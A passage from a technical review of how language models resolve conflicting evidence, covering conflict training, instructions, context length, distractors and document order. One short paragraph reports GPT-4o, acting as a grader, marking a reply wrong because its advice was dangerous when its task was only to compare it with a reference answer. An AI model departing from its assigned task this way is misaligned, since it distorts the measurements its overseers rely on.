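More recent methods train on contradictions directly. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and the training favours whatever worked. Their model made five attempts per question. Attempt $i$ received a reward $r_i$ of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its influence on the training depended on its advantage, which compares that reward with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the five attempts:

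$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one attempt in five succeeds, its advantage is about 2 and each failure's is about −0.5. If all five fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A training set that mixes context-memory and inter-context conflicts can therefore teach mostly one type if the other produces weaker signals.

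ReCon tracks the average size of the advantages for each type of conflict. When one type's average falls behind the others, it returns to questions of that type on which every attempt failed. It picks a promising failed attempt and restarts it from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped, which is more likely to produce a success than starting over.

On the ConflictBank test set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2 on context-memory conflicts and 78.4 on inter-context conflicts after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture. ReCon raised these scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, to 83.0 and 82.0. On a second test set that the model hadn't trained on, the combined score rose from 53.3 to 58.7, so some of the benefit carried over, but the model still made many errors.

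Training on the two types one after the other worked worse than training on them together. When the model trained on inter-context conflicts first, its final score on them was 70.8, compared with 78.4 under joint training. When it trained on context-memory conflicts first, its final score on those was 69.2, compared with 74.2. This is good evidence that training shapes how a model resolves conflicts, but it suggests that models don't learn a single general skill for resolving them. ReCon needs labels for the type of each conflict, and Ma and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

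*Learning to Forget* proposed in March 2026 to add a trained "forgetting gate" to the transformer to handle outdated entries in an update log. The idea was inspired by how sleep is thought to consolidate memories. The gate gives each stored entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the system adds $\beta \log r$ to the entry's attention score. Under softmax, this multiplies the entry's weight by $r^{\beta}$. The experiments used $\beta = 5$, so a retention score of 0.01 cuts the weight by a factor of ten billion.

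The test used a model with only about 793,000 parameters. With the gate, it returned the current value 97.0% of the time when an item had received 10 values, but only 16.5% of the time with 30, even though its training had included items with up to 30 values. The paper gives two explanations for the drop. The more likely one seems to be that the gate failed to distinguish so many similar entries. The other is that attention leaked to the 29 outdated entries, but if each had a retention score of 0.01, their combined weight would be negligible unless their original scores were enormously higher than the current value's.

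The comparison with ordinary attention is also uninformative. Without the gate, the model was right only 8.0% of the time even with a single value and nothing to interfere with it. It evidently hadn't learned the basic task, so we can't learn much about interference from its low scores with more values.

### Changing only the instruction

An instruction can change a model's answer within a single prompt, without retraining. Jeripity Venkata tested this as the third of three regimes, using 100 PopQA questions and the same five models as before. Each prompt contained a sentence with a false answer. One version included an instruction to use only the document. The other included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

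The models gave the document's answer almost every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, they gave it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Those percentages appear to leave out replies that supported neither answer. The table shows the percentage of all replies to the own-knowledge prompt that still adopted the document's false answer.

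| Model | All 100 questions | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 55.9 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 76.5 | 39.4 |

With no instruction about sources, the same models had adopted false answers of this kind 85% to 99% of the time. The result for Gemini is the most striking, because it had kept adopting false answers even after giving its own answer first. Gemini could evidently avoid repeating them, but by default it used the document's answer.

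These figures show how far an instruction can shift a model, but not how to make it accurate. A model that rejects the false answer may still give another wrong one, particularly about an obscure film. The test also used only false documents. Telling a model to distrust its documents would presumably make it reject correct ones too, which would defeat the purpose of retrieving up-to-date information. The own-knowledge prompt also warned of possible errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the warning.

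Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task more systematically. They used questions to which real sources give different answers and identified the answer each model consistently gave. They then showed the model a passage supporting that answer, a different but plausible answer, or an absurd one. If a model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was that the pull of Mars's gravity had caused them, and the absurd one was that a dance party had.

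GPT-5.2 was told to answer four-option multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model usually gave. Accuracy was 89.2% when the prompt included a passage that agreed with that answer, 71.8% with an absurd passage, and 33.7% with a plausible one, which isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. The plausible passages came from real sources, so a model that switched its answer hadn't necessarily got its facts wrong, but it had failed to follow the instruction.

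Even when told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Conflict made little difference when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence, which supports the idea that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the scores, but passages that contradicted the model still lowered them, so an instruction doesn't completely control which source a model uses.

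GPT-5.5 resisted false answers much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment than GPT-5.2 did here. The newer model may be better at following instructions, and the warning about errors may have helped. But the documents were also very different: GPT-5.5 was given a single sentence, often with a random name in it, while GPT-5.2 was given a real passage that made a reasonable case. GPT-5.2 did much better against absurd passages than plausible ones, which suggests that the weighing view explains part of the result even when the instruction is clear.

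The same problem can affect models that grade other models' answers. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one passage said that people can treat a toothache at home, then recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice and its claim that most sudden tooth pain can be treated at home. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the grader's task was only to compare the reply with the reference answer.

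On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90. The sample is small, but the gap is a reminder that trained knowledge can also distort the measurements this research relies on.

### Eight near-identical requests

If the limit on retrieval capacity were fixed, newer models shouldn't get much better at telling similar items apart. One test of this is MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution), which OpenAI maintains. It places eight near-identical requests, such as requests for a poem about tapirs, in a long conversation full of similar requests and replies. Each of the eight gets a different poem in reply. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of those poems, such as the sixth, which it can only tell from the other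 seven by position. The score is the average textual match between the model's reply and the correct one.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5% and Astra scored 100%. In conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8% and Astra scored 96.3%. The announcement's table gives no scores for Claude or Gemini models on this test.

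These scores are hard to reconcile with a low limit that applies to every language model. They are compatible with a limit that training can raise. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the chance of copying the right value falls to one half when the number of competing values, $k$, reaches a level set by the right value's lead in attention score, $\Delta$:

$$k = e^{\Delta}$$

Raising the lead from 3 to 6 moves the point at which errors appear from about 20 competing values to about 400. Each extra point of lead multiplies the number of competitors a model can handle by roughly 2.7. On this account, training could remove interference from a test with eight similar items but leave it in a log with thousands. Competition would still cause the errors, but the number of competitors needed to produce them would depend on the model.

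The scores don't show that training caused the improvement, either. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities in general to work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say which of these helped on MRCR. It also reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. A model that reasons for longer could list the matching requests and count them before it answers, which would reduce errors even if its attention separated similar items no better.

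MRCR also doesn't test the hardest part of a real conflict, which is choosing which text to rely on. The final request always specifies which item to return, and all eight replies are genuine parts of the conversation. The equivalent question about the patient's log would be "What was the second blood-pressure reading?", and the answer is 128 however many other readings there are. But if a nurse recorded the discharge reading as 125 and a doctor's note gave it as 135, a model could find both entries and still have no basis for choosing which to report.

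## Is the damage done by length or by competing statements?

Length and competing statements are hard to separate as causes of a model's mistakes, because a longer text usually contains more statements that resemble the right one. But they call for different fixes. Suppose a hospital wants a model to make fewer mistakes when it answers from a patient's log. If length itself causes the mistakes, the hospital could shorten the log by leaving out meal orders and routine notes. If competing statements cause them, it could keep the log long but remove the outdated blood-pressure readings and settle the disagreement between the nurse and the doctor.

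### Two studies from 2025

*Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software company Chroma, gave the problem its popular name. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In most of the tests, it hid one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and asked the model about it. In one test, it asked about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Every model got worse as the haystack grew, and declined faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's.

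Chroma concluded that it had isolated the effect of length, since only the amount of irrelevant text changed. But writing advice was a common theme in the haystack's essays, and the researchers wrote the needles to blend in with that theme. They checked that no other passage answered the question, but a longer haystack still contained more passages that came close to answering it. Adding a single distractor, such as advice from a college *professor*, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Length alone also can't explain why shuffling the haystack's sentences, which leaves its length unchanged, improved performance across all 18 models.

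*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that share almost no words with the needle, the sentence containing the answer. A typical question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. The researchers filtered rival answers out of the haystack, the text surrounding the needle, yet accuracy across 13 models still fell as the haystack grew. When the question and needle did share words, accuracy stayed near 98% at 32,000 tokens.

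The attention formula suggests why wording matters so much. In the invented example from the start, a discharge reading with a weight of 100 kept 0.91 of the attention among 1,000 neutral tokens. If a weaker match reduced its weight to 1, its share would fall to 1/11, or 0.09, even with no competing statements. So a needle that matches the question poorly may be lost in text where a well-matched one would still be found. But NoLiMa's questions also require an extra step of reasoning, so we can't tell from its scores whether length disrupts the search or the reasoning. Small models still score poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

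### Losses with the added text hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. On the easier task of adding three of 50 listed variables, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% within about 7,000 tokens.

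Essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, and then masked the added tokens so that the model could attend only to the problem itself. Masked tokens still take up positions, so the facts and the question stay thousands of positions apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, nothing added | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, nothing added | Mistral 7B, 30,000 hidden tokens |
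|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Hidden text can't compete for attention, so competition can't explain these losses. The researchers also tested whether the distance between the facts and the question was responsible. They kept the two side by side and put 30,000 spaces before them. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

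Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between facts and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes adding the variables. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, while Gemini gained 6.2. The published figures for Claude are identical for adding variables and for coding, including the starting score. This looks like a copying error, so the figures are hard to use.

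Du and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from their view. The model first recites the relevant facts, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, so part of the benefit probably comes from reciting the problem. The remedy is useful in practice, but it removes any distracting content along with the length, so its success doesn't show which of them did the damage.

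### Neutral text and rival codes

Liu reached the opposite conclusion about retrieval in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026). Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the prompt's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. This text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (more sentences about secret codes, each for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51). Some of the competing sentences happened to give the river a different code, which made them rivals.

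The loss from a condition $c$ compares the probability $p$ of the correct code in that condition with its probability when nothing surrounds the evidence:

$$\Delta_c = \log \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_c}$$

For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with neutral numbers and 4.76 with competing sentences. The competing sentences left the correct code with less than 1% of its original probability ($e^{-4.76} \approx 0.009$), while the neutral text left it with 99.6%. At every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 100% with neutral text and 11% to 21% with competing text. Of the other four models, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, three were also almost unaffected by neutral text, though Liu tested them on it only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, scored 91% with neutral text at 2,048 tokens.

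Competing statements caused most of the damage. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when no sentence gave the river another code, even if the prompt was full of codes for other things. When at least one sentence did, accuracy was 25% to 52%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss rose from 0.03 with no competing statements to 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

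However, these prompts have the same flaw as the secret-code test by Ghaffari and colleagues. Nothing marked any of the river's codes as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, with a 25% chance of success against three rival codes. At 2,048 tokens there were 3.2 rivals on average, so guessing would produce much of the drop in accuracy. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50, and a score of 11% to 21% is better than chance.

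The size of the loss suggests that the models handled the contradiction badly. A model that divided its probability evenly between two codes would have a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, about half the 1.37 that Liu measured. Qwen probably put most of its probability on one code, and often on the wrong one. But the low accuracy doesn't show that the models failed to find the evidence. The proposed cure, removing the contradictions, also requires knowing which statement to keep.

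The constant-length test by Guo and colleagues, in which the question had a right answer, is better evidence that competing statements can hurt retrieval. Liu's clearest contribution is the finding that 32,000 visible tokens of neutral text did not hurt retrieval in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which means that length alone doesn't always do damage.

### How well attention predicts the errors

On every trial, Liu also measured attention mass, the share of attention that goes to the evidence. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when nothing surrounded it, then averaged their attention mass in the longer prompts. This share was 0.51–0.77 in the short prompts and fell to 0.17–0.31 with competing text.

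Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of $1/a^*$, where $a^*$ is the evidence's attention mass, explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Most of those trials used prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, a fourfold range that limited how much variance length could explain. But the difference persisted between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention mass explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%.

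If a model's probability of copying the evidence equaled the attention mass on that evidence, halving the mass would halve the probability of the right code. The fitted slope for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.22, so on average halving the mass multiplied the probability by $2^{-2.22}$, or about 0.21. But there was a threshold at a mass of about 0.35. The loss stayed near zero above it and rose steeply below it, which would explain why a prompt can contain a lot of clutter before the model starts making errors.

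These are correlations, as Liu acknowledges, and the heads' attention might reflect the model's choice of code without causing it. Guo and colleagues improved accuracy by moving attention from old values to the current one, which makes a causal role more plausible in small models. When there were no competing statements, attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. It mostly distinguishes prompts that contain a contradiction from those that don't.

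### Why hiding text may be a poor control

The results for hidden and visible text seem to conflict, and Liu argues that the masking itself causes the loss. Masking removes the text's content but leaves two sentences 30,000 positions apart with nothing between them, which rarely if ever happens in training. The damage may come from this unfamiliar gap.

Liu tested this by leaving the same text visible. At 32,000 tokens, numbers reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points when they were masked but did not reduce it when they were visible. Accuracy with the three kinds of neutral text was 48% to 54% when the text was masked and 96% to 99% when it was visible. Similarly, in one result from Du and colleagues, Llama's coding score fell by 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens but by only 19.4 points with 30,000 visible spaces. If the added tokens themselves caused the drop, masking them shouldn't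 lower scores further.

Liu repeated the masking experiment on exam questions, which require reasoning, and again found large losses, from 11.3 to 17.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B with 7,500 or more masked tokens. Liu did not test visible neutral text at those lengths. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of the exam questions correctly with nothing added, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked, and 36.0% with visible spaces. The spaces lowered accuracy by far the most, even though they contained no competing statements. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably rare in training, so this result could reflect unfamiliar input more than length.

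Liu describes the masked condition as the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect, but that overlooks the first experiment by Du and colleagues. They added ordinary, visible essays that gave no alternative values for the variables, and Llama still lost more than half its accuracy at adding the variables. Essays may distract a model in ways that repeated sentences don't. Even so, a shorter prompt would have helped, and removing contradictions would not have, because the essays didn't contradict the problem.

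### The first few misleading passages

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) avoided the problem of unanswerable questions in *The First Drop of Ink* by including one passage with the answer in each prompt. The other passages were either easy distractors (a repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia passages) or hard ones (passages that a search engine had ranked as relevant but that lacked the answer). They held the prompt length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the proportion of hard distractors, $p$.

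On Natural Questions with 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy occurred as $p$ rose from 0 to 10%. If accuracy had fallen steadily, only 10% of the loss would have occurred in that range. The loss was also concentrated at low values of $p$ in most of the other combinations of model, length and question set tested.

Gao and colleagues derive this curve from the attention formula. Let $a$ be the total weight the distractors would have, relative to the evidence, if they were all easy, and $b$ their total weight if they were all hard. Leaving out the question and instructions, the evidence's share of attention is

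$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information, hard distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than the repeated filler sentence. Since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, each hard token had roughly 340 times the weight of an easy one ($b = 340a$). In a long context, making 10% of the distractors hard therefore cuts the evidence's attention to about 1/35 of its original level. Making the other 90% hard as well cuts it to about 1/340 of that level, so the first 10% causes nearly all of the drop. Accuracy doesn't track attention this closely, since a smaller share of its loss came from the first 10%.

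Unlike the previous result, a further experiment by the same team supports length as the cause. The researchers started with 131,000 tokens and gradually removed passages. In one version, 80% of the distractors were hard, and they removed only those. In the other, 20% were hard and they removed only random passages, so about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the prompt throughout. Accuracy rose almost equally in both versions as the prompt shrank to 47,000 tokens.

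Competition doesn't easily explain the gain in the second version, because all of the hard distractors were still there. Shortening the prompt helped on its own. The two versions diverged only at 27,000 tokens, where the first had almost no hard distractors left and did better. So both length and competition mattered for these 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A system that filters out most misleading passages may improve mainly because its prompt gets shorter. It will get the separate benefit of reduced competition only if it removes nearly all of them.

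Partial cleaning also achieved little in a smaller experiment. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2 gave exactly correct answers 24.5% of the time when the other 19 snippets were hard distractors, and 52.5% when it saw only the right snippet. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant snippets of the same length raised its score to 30.5%, recovering 6 of the 28 points lost. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the gain was 4.5 points, which is within the range of chance, and it disappeared with 80-word snippets. Repantis and colleagues take these results as evidence of competition separate from length. But four hard distractors were left in, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining loss came from them and how much from having 20 snippets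 to read.

### What larger models lose

Larger models seem to tolerate neutral text well when they only have to look something up. In the fixed-length test by Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated things, and was 96.7% accurate when those records used the same template.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested newer models in August 2026. One of the tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about who went where and what they carried among passages from novels. Arjmandi shortened each prompt in two ways, either by cutting out the middle regardless of its content or by cutting only the novels. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after removing three-quarters of the text. (The two full-length scores differ slightly because Arjmandi ran each model twice.)

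| Model | Full prompt, then middle removed | Full prompt, then only novels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 → 5.8 | 19.6 → 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 → 15.8 | 32.5 → 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 → 28.3 | 72.5 → 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 → 30.8 | 93.3 → 95.0 |

Removing the middle of the prompt left every relevant fact intact in only 0.8% of prompts, so the poor results come from deleting the evidence. Studies that shorten prompts this way can't show whether length hurts. Removing only the novels significantly helped Haiku and Sonnet, although the facts, including any outdated locations, stayed the same. This suggests that length, or at least the amount of ordinary text, causes some of their errors. On a second test, tracing paths through a network, removing irrelevant links made no significant difference to any of the four models.

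Arjmandi explains the flat results for Opus and GPT-5.5 by saying both were already at their ceiling. That is reasonable for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus, which was wrong more than a quarter of the time. On questions that needed one fact, Opus scored 100% with no novels and 95% to 100% with 32,000 tokens of them. On questions that needed two facts, it scored 90% with no novels and 35% to 40% with 32,000 tokens. With a quarter of that text, it still scored 35%.

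Each of those figures comes from only 20 questions, so the tests need repeating. But a fall from 90% to 40% is far too large to be due to chance alone, and it fits the results from small models. Visible text without competing statements does little damage when the model has to look up a single fact, but can do a lot when it has to combine facts. This difference would reconcile the results of Liu, whose task was a lookup, with those of Du and colleagues, whose tasks mostly required reasoning.

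To find out whether length or competing statements do the damage in large models, researchers would need to vary the two independently, using questions that have a right answer, such as a patient's latest blood pressure or the change between the last two readings. They would first keep the number of old readings fixed while adding up to several hundred thousand tokens of visible, ordinary text, then keep the length fixed while adding old readings. If accuracy on the calculation fell as the text grew, even when the log contained only the two readings needed, length would be a cause in its own right. If accuracy fell only as old readings were added, shortening the log would help only by removing some of them, and it would be better to remove them directly.

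## Does the order of the same evidence change the answer?

Cutting text from a log, or deleting its old readings, changes what the model reads. Swapping two documents changes nothing except their order, which makes it a cleaner test of the four explanations. Take the two web pages that disagree about vaping, and suppose that neither has a date. On the weighing view, each page shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" by an amount that depends on its content. If the pages $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent, the Bayesian formula becomes

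$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid c_1, c_2)}{p(\text{no} \mid c_1, c_2)} = \log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} + \log \frac{p(c_1 \mid \text{yes})}{p(c_1 \mid \text{no})} + \log \frac{p(c_2 \mid \text{yes})}{p(c_2 \mid \text{no})}$$

Reordering the evidence does not change its total weight, so a reader who weighs the evidence should give the same answer both times. The surface-form view allows the answer to change, since position is part of presentation. The competition view makes no clear prediction, because reordering changes neither the number of competing statements nor their similarity.

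The test only works when order carries no information. In the patient's log, the last reading is the current one, so a model that ignored order couldn't find it. Order can also matter in search results, though less obviously: search engines put the best matches at the top, so a reader might reasonably give the top result a little extra weight.

### "Lost in the Middle" and newer models

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, drew wide attention to how the position of evidence in a prompt affects a model's answers. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different places in the prompt. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. None of the other documents argued for a different answer, so the experiment tested whether models could find the evidence, not which of two opposing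 documents they would follow.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this setup with newer models. They put the right document in one of five places among 20, asked 500 questions in each of four languages, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst positions:

$$\Delta = \max_k A(k) - \min_k A(k)$$

Here $A(k)$ is accuracy with the right document in position $k$. In English, the gap was 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other seven, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because this measure can't be negative and 2.1 points is only about ten questions. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Averaged over the four languages, the gap was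 4.1 points for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

Strong models now seem to find a single fact about equally well wherever it appears in the prompt. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact was, even when the prompt was near its maximum length. Reasoning depends more on position. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school mathematics and science questions placed within longer prompts. Some models did much worse when the question was in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end, and the drop grew with the prompt's length.

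*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproduction study with current models, found that the choice of test topics accounts for much of the disagreement between earlier papers. A small set of topics can hide an order effect or exaggerate it. When the documents came from a real search system, the effect also depended heavily on how good the search was and which model read the results. In one such case, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared two orderings of the same passages. Putting the more relevant passages earlier improved the answers in 15 of 20 combinations of model and prompt size and made them worse in two. The 20 results came from only four models, so they aren't independent.

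### The same two medical documents in both orders

Han and colleagues tested whether order matters when the documents contradict each other. For each of their 920 health questions, they swapped the order of the correct and the incorrect document. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, correct document first | Accuracy, incorrect document first | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
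| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 61.5 | 25.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5 | 71.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 | 72.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 | 81.5 | 11.4 |
| Mean | 82.5 | 71.4 | 18.6 |

Every model did worse when the incorrect document came first. The models averaged 82.4% with no documents, almost exactly the same with the correct document first, and 11 points lower with the incorrect one first. The two opposing documents therefore did not cancel out. If they had, each model would have fallen back on what it learned in training and scored about as well as it did with no documents, in either order.

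To check that these gaps weren't due to chance, Han and colleagues used McNemar's test, which takes only the questions a model got right in one order and wrong in the other, and asks whether the split between the two directions is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. On a yes/no question, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate $f$ and the accuracy gap $g$ therefore reveal the split:

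$$\text{right only with the correct document first} = \frac{f+g}{2}, \qquad \text{right only with it second} = \frac{f-g}{2}$$

For Phi-4, these shares are about 22% and 3% of all questions, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, they come to about 62 and 43 questions, and the accuracy gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Swapping the documents still changed 105 of its answers, so order can affect a model's answers even without a clear bias toward either position.

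Random variation between runs can't explain the changes, because the researchers didn't sample replies but took whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability. Some of the changes were also large. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 1.000 with the correct document first and 0.000 with the incorrect one first. One document said that workouts raise "heart-protecting HDL cholesterol" and lower triglycerides, and the other said that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol *directly*. A careful reader might have been unsure of the answer, but had no reason to switch from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other because the order changed.

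Putting the incorrect document first cut the models' average accuracy by 11.1 points but their average confidence by only 1.1 points. Han and colleagues therefore trained a detector to predict confident errors, and combined its output with the model's confidence to decide which questions to leave unanswered. When the incorrect document came first and the models answered half the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than with confidence alone. However, they trained a separate detector for each document order, and people running a real system wouldn't know whether the incorrect document came first, and so which detector to use.

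The six models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning first or pointing out the contradiction. These flip rates are good evidence about small models forced to choose, but larger models that can write a full answer may flip less often.

### The first document's share of an answer

Free-form answers need a different measure, because a summary can draw on several documents at once. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Let $v(S)$ be the average log-probability per token that a separate small model gives to the finished answer when it sees only the documents in the set $S$. With two documents, the first one's contribution is

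$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

A document's contribution is the average of what it adds to the answer's score on its own and what it adds when the other document is already there. Suppose the answer scores −3.0 with no documents, −1.4 with only the first, −2.4 with only the second and −1.2 with both. The first document adds 1.6 on its own and 1.2 when the second is already there, so it contributes 1.4. The second adds 0.6 and 0.2, so it contributes 0.4. Their shares of the total are 78% and 22%.

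In one type of question, the documents describe different people with the same name, such as Peter Cusack the musician and Peter Cusack the rugby league player, and a good answer covers both. When Llama 3.1 8B answered such questions, the first document's share was 69.0%, although an even split among the roughly three documents per question would have given it about a third. The first document's share was 38.4% when the documents differed in their level of detail and 35.0% when they took opposing viewpoints, with about five documents per question in both cases. Earlier documents also had larger shares in the other six models Yang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

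The first document might contribute more because of its content, for instance if the dataset tended to list the better-known person first. To check, the researchers shuffled the documents. "Evidence 1" still had the largest share in Llama's answers, with 59.0% for shared names, 35.3% for levels of detail and 47.4% for viewpoints. They attribute this to position, but the paper doesn't make clear whether "Evidence 1" means the document that came first after the shuffle or the one that was first originally. Their explanation is right if it means the former, but the latter would suggest that content was the cause.

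The exact shares also depend on the small model that does the scoring. The paper's index of how unevenly a model uses its documents runs from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (completely uneven). On shared names, Llama's index was 41.5 with the usual scorer and 27.7 with Gemma 2B. Changing the scorer had little effect on the ranking of the seven models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

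### Stronger models and scientific evidence

Two studies from October 2026 tested stronger models and let most of them reason before answering. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took designs for machine-learning experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with one added flaw, typically changing 2% of the text. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and picked the sounder design each time.

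The researchers report accuracy averaged over the two orders, and a stricter figure that counts a pair only if the model was right both times. A model that is right in only one order gets half credit on the first measure and none on the second, so

$$\text{flip rate} = 2 \times (\text{average accuracy} - \text{accuracy in both orders})$$

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 66% accuracy but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so it changed its choice on nearly half of them. GPT-5.5 changed its choice on 14% of pairs. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs and changed their choice on roughly one pair in six.

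These flip rates are probably too high for experiment designs in general. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had already solved in both orders, and they ran each order only once, so some changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But random variation wouldn't explain why, when a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first.

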